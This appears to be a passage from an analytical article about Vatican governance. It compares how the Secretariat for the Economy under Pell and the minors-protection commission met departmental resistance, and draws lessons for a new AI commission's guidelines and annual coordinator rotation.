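Two older Vatican bodies better show what happens when a coordinator asks departments for something they don't want to give. The Secretariat for the Economy had far more power than the AI commission. Francis created it in February 2014 to supervise the finances of the Holy See and Vatican City State, and put George Pell, an Australian cardinal, in charge. Pell could require budgets and accounts from departments that had long kept their own books. That December he announced that his staff had found hundreds of millions of euros that were held in departments' separate accounts and missing from the Holy See's balance sheet.

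The Secretariat of State resisted Pell most. In April 2016 it suspended an outside audit that Pell's side had begun a few months earlier with the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers. The Vatican said the problem was the terms of the contract. The firm later returned in a smaller role.

In July 2016 Francis returned several of the secretariat's functions to the office that manages the Holy See's property, reasoning that the people who supervise money shouldn't also administer it. This is a sound rule in any institution, but it took away a good part of Pell's influence. Pell left Rome in 2017 to face charges of child sexual abuse in Australia, where the High Court overturned his convictions in 2020. Francis didn't name a new prefect until November 2019.

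Pell had a mandate from the pope and was one of his closest advisers. But Pell's opponents could also talk to the pope, and they had run the Curia's affairs for much longer. A leader's support helps a coordinator less when the coordinator's opponents can ask for it too.

Later reforms strengthened the economy secretariat. At the end of 2020, after heavy losses on a building in London, Francis ordered the Secretariat of State to hand over its investments and property. Under the 2022 constitution, the economy secretariat prepares the Holy See's annual budget and authorises hiring. It also has a strong form of clearance power, because certain sales and unusual transactions are invalid without its consent. But the London losses had also weakened the Secretariat of State, which had resisted Pell, so the new powers may not fully explain any improvement.

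### Why Marie Collins resigned

The Pontifical Commission for the Protection of Minors is a closer match for the AI commission, because it could recommend measures but had to rely on other departments to carry them out. Francis set it up in March 2014. Marie Collins, an Irish campaigner and survivor of childhood abuse by a priest, was one of its first members. She resigned in March 2017 and blamed resistance in the Curia, especially in the doctrine department, which handled abuse cases.

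According to Collins, Francis accepted a recommendation that victims who wrote to the Vatican should receive a reply, but the department refused to carry it out. In 2015 he also approved a new tribunal for bishops who failed to act on abuse. The department raised legal difficulties, and the tribunal never opened.

Cardinal Gerhard Müller, who ran the doctrine department, answered in public that local bishops were better placed to reply to victims and that existing offices could already deal with negligent bishops. His first point has some merit, since a bishop can meet a victim and an official in Rome usually can't, but a department should make that argument before the pope decides. Francis had in effect accepted the department's position on the tribunal in 2016, when he issued a law that left cases of negligent bishops to existing offices.

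The 2022 constitution placed the commission inside the doctrine dicastery, with its own staff and a president whom the pope appoints. Its job is still to advise the pope, propose measures and help bishops develop guidelines. The move could give the commission more influence over the dicastery, which handles the cases, or make it dependent on an office that had resisted it. Hans Zollner, a German Jesuit and founding member, resigned in 2023 and complained, among other things, that he didn't know what rules governed the commission's relationship with the dicastery. In 2024 the commission gained a different kind of power when it published the first of the annual reports Francis had asked for, which can make a lack of cooperation visible to outsiders.

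The table compares the three bodies.

| Body | What it could compel at first | Who resisted | What changed later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secretariat for the Economy | Budgets, accounts and common financial rules | Mainly the Secretariat of State | Lost functions in 2016; has budget, hiring and clearance powers under the 2022 constitution |
| Commission for the Protection of Minors | Nothing | Mainly the doctrine department, according to Collins | Moved into that department in 2022; now publishes annual reports |
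| AI commission | Nothing | Nobody in public so far | Too early to tell |

The AI commission has avoided public conflict partly because it has asked for little. The seven institutions can describe their AI projects to one another without giving up assets such as an investment fund. Conflict is more likely once the guidelines prohibit something an office finds convenient, such as putting personnel files into a commercial chatbot.

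Collins's experience suggests that even the pope's signature on the guidelines wouldn't guarantee that departments followed them. The commission should therefore propose someone to check compliance. It could ask each office to state by a fixed date which AI tools it uses, and ask the Secretariat for the Economy to write the main rules into its purchasing policies. The secretariat could do this with its existing powers, so the commission wouldn't need to seek new ones.

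A church without a pope would have to rely on persuasion from the start. In the Church of England, the General Synod makes church law and diocesan bishops have considerable independence, so the Archbishop of Canterbury can't order every diocese to adopt one AI policy. This may be less of a disadvantage than it sounds, because the commission on minors had the pope's approval and still had to persuade the department that would do the work.

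### Should the coordinator change every year?

AI raises questions of doctrine, education, communication and human development, and a permanent coordinator could start to treat the whole subject as its own. Rotation guards against this, because under the rescript a coordinator that tries to take over may soon have to hand the role to another member. A coordinator also has a reason to treat the others fairly, because one of them may be in charge next year. A new coordinator might notice something its predecessor neglected. The communication dicastery, for instance, would probably pay more attention to faked videos of the pope.

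The dispute over single and shared leads was partly about who writes the first draft. Rotation doesn't settle that, because the coordinator could still write every text during its year. It would be better for two or three members to draft the guidelines and the others to review them.

The main argument against rotation is that terms are short. A commission that meets monthly has about 12 meetings in a term. The Vatican's commission is about halfway through its first year and has not yet issued its guidelines. If the role moves in the middle of 2027, the next coordinator could inherit an unfinished draft and contacts who know the previous coordinator instead. The rescript provides no permanent staff or budget to carry the work over. A department that expects to lose the role soon also has less reason to spend its own money on it.

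In April 2022, Francis set up another interdicasterial commission, chaired by Archbishop Filippo Iannone, to revise the Curia's regulations. The Vatican published the new regulations in November 2025, about three and a half years later and under a different pope. With annual rotation, the commission would have been on its fourth coordinator by then. It also had advantages that the AI commission lacks. The new constitution had made the revision necessary, and the members included the prefect of the Secretariat for the Economy and the Secretariat of State's deputy for general affairs. Because the conditions were so different, this single case can't show that having a fixed chairman was the reason it succeeded.

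Czerny no longer runs a department, so the others have little reason to suspect him of trying to enlarge one. But he has also lost the regular audiences that come with being a prefect, and he got the commission approved in an audience. He turned 80 in July. His mandate comes from Smerilli, so it will probably end when her dicastery gives up the coordinating role, unless the next coordinator asks him to stay.

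Rotation suits a group that mainly exchanges information, because a new coordinator can pick that up fairly quickly, but it suits drafting guidelines much less. The rescript allows Leo to renew the first term, so he could delay the rotation until the guidelines are finished. He could also name the next coordinator a few months early, which nothing in the rescript prevents, so that the two can work together before the handover.
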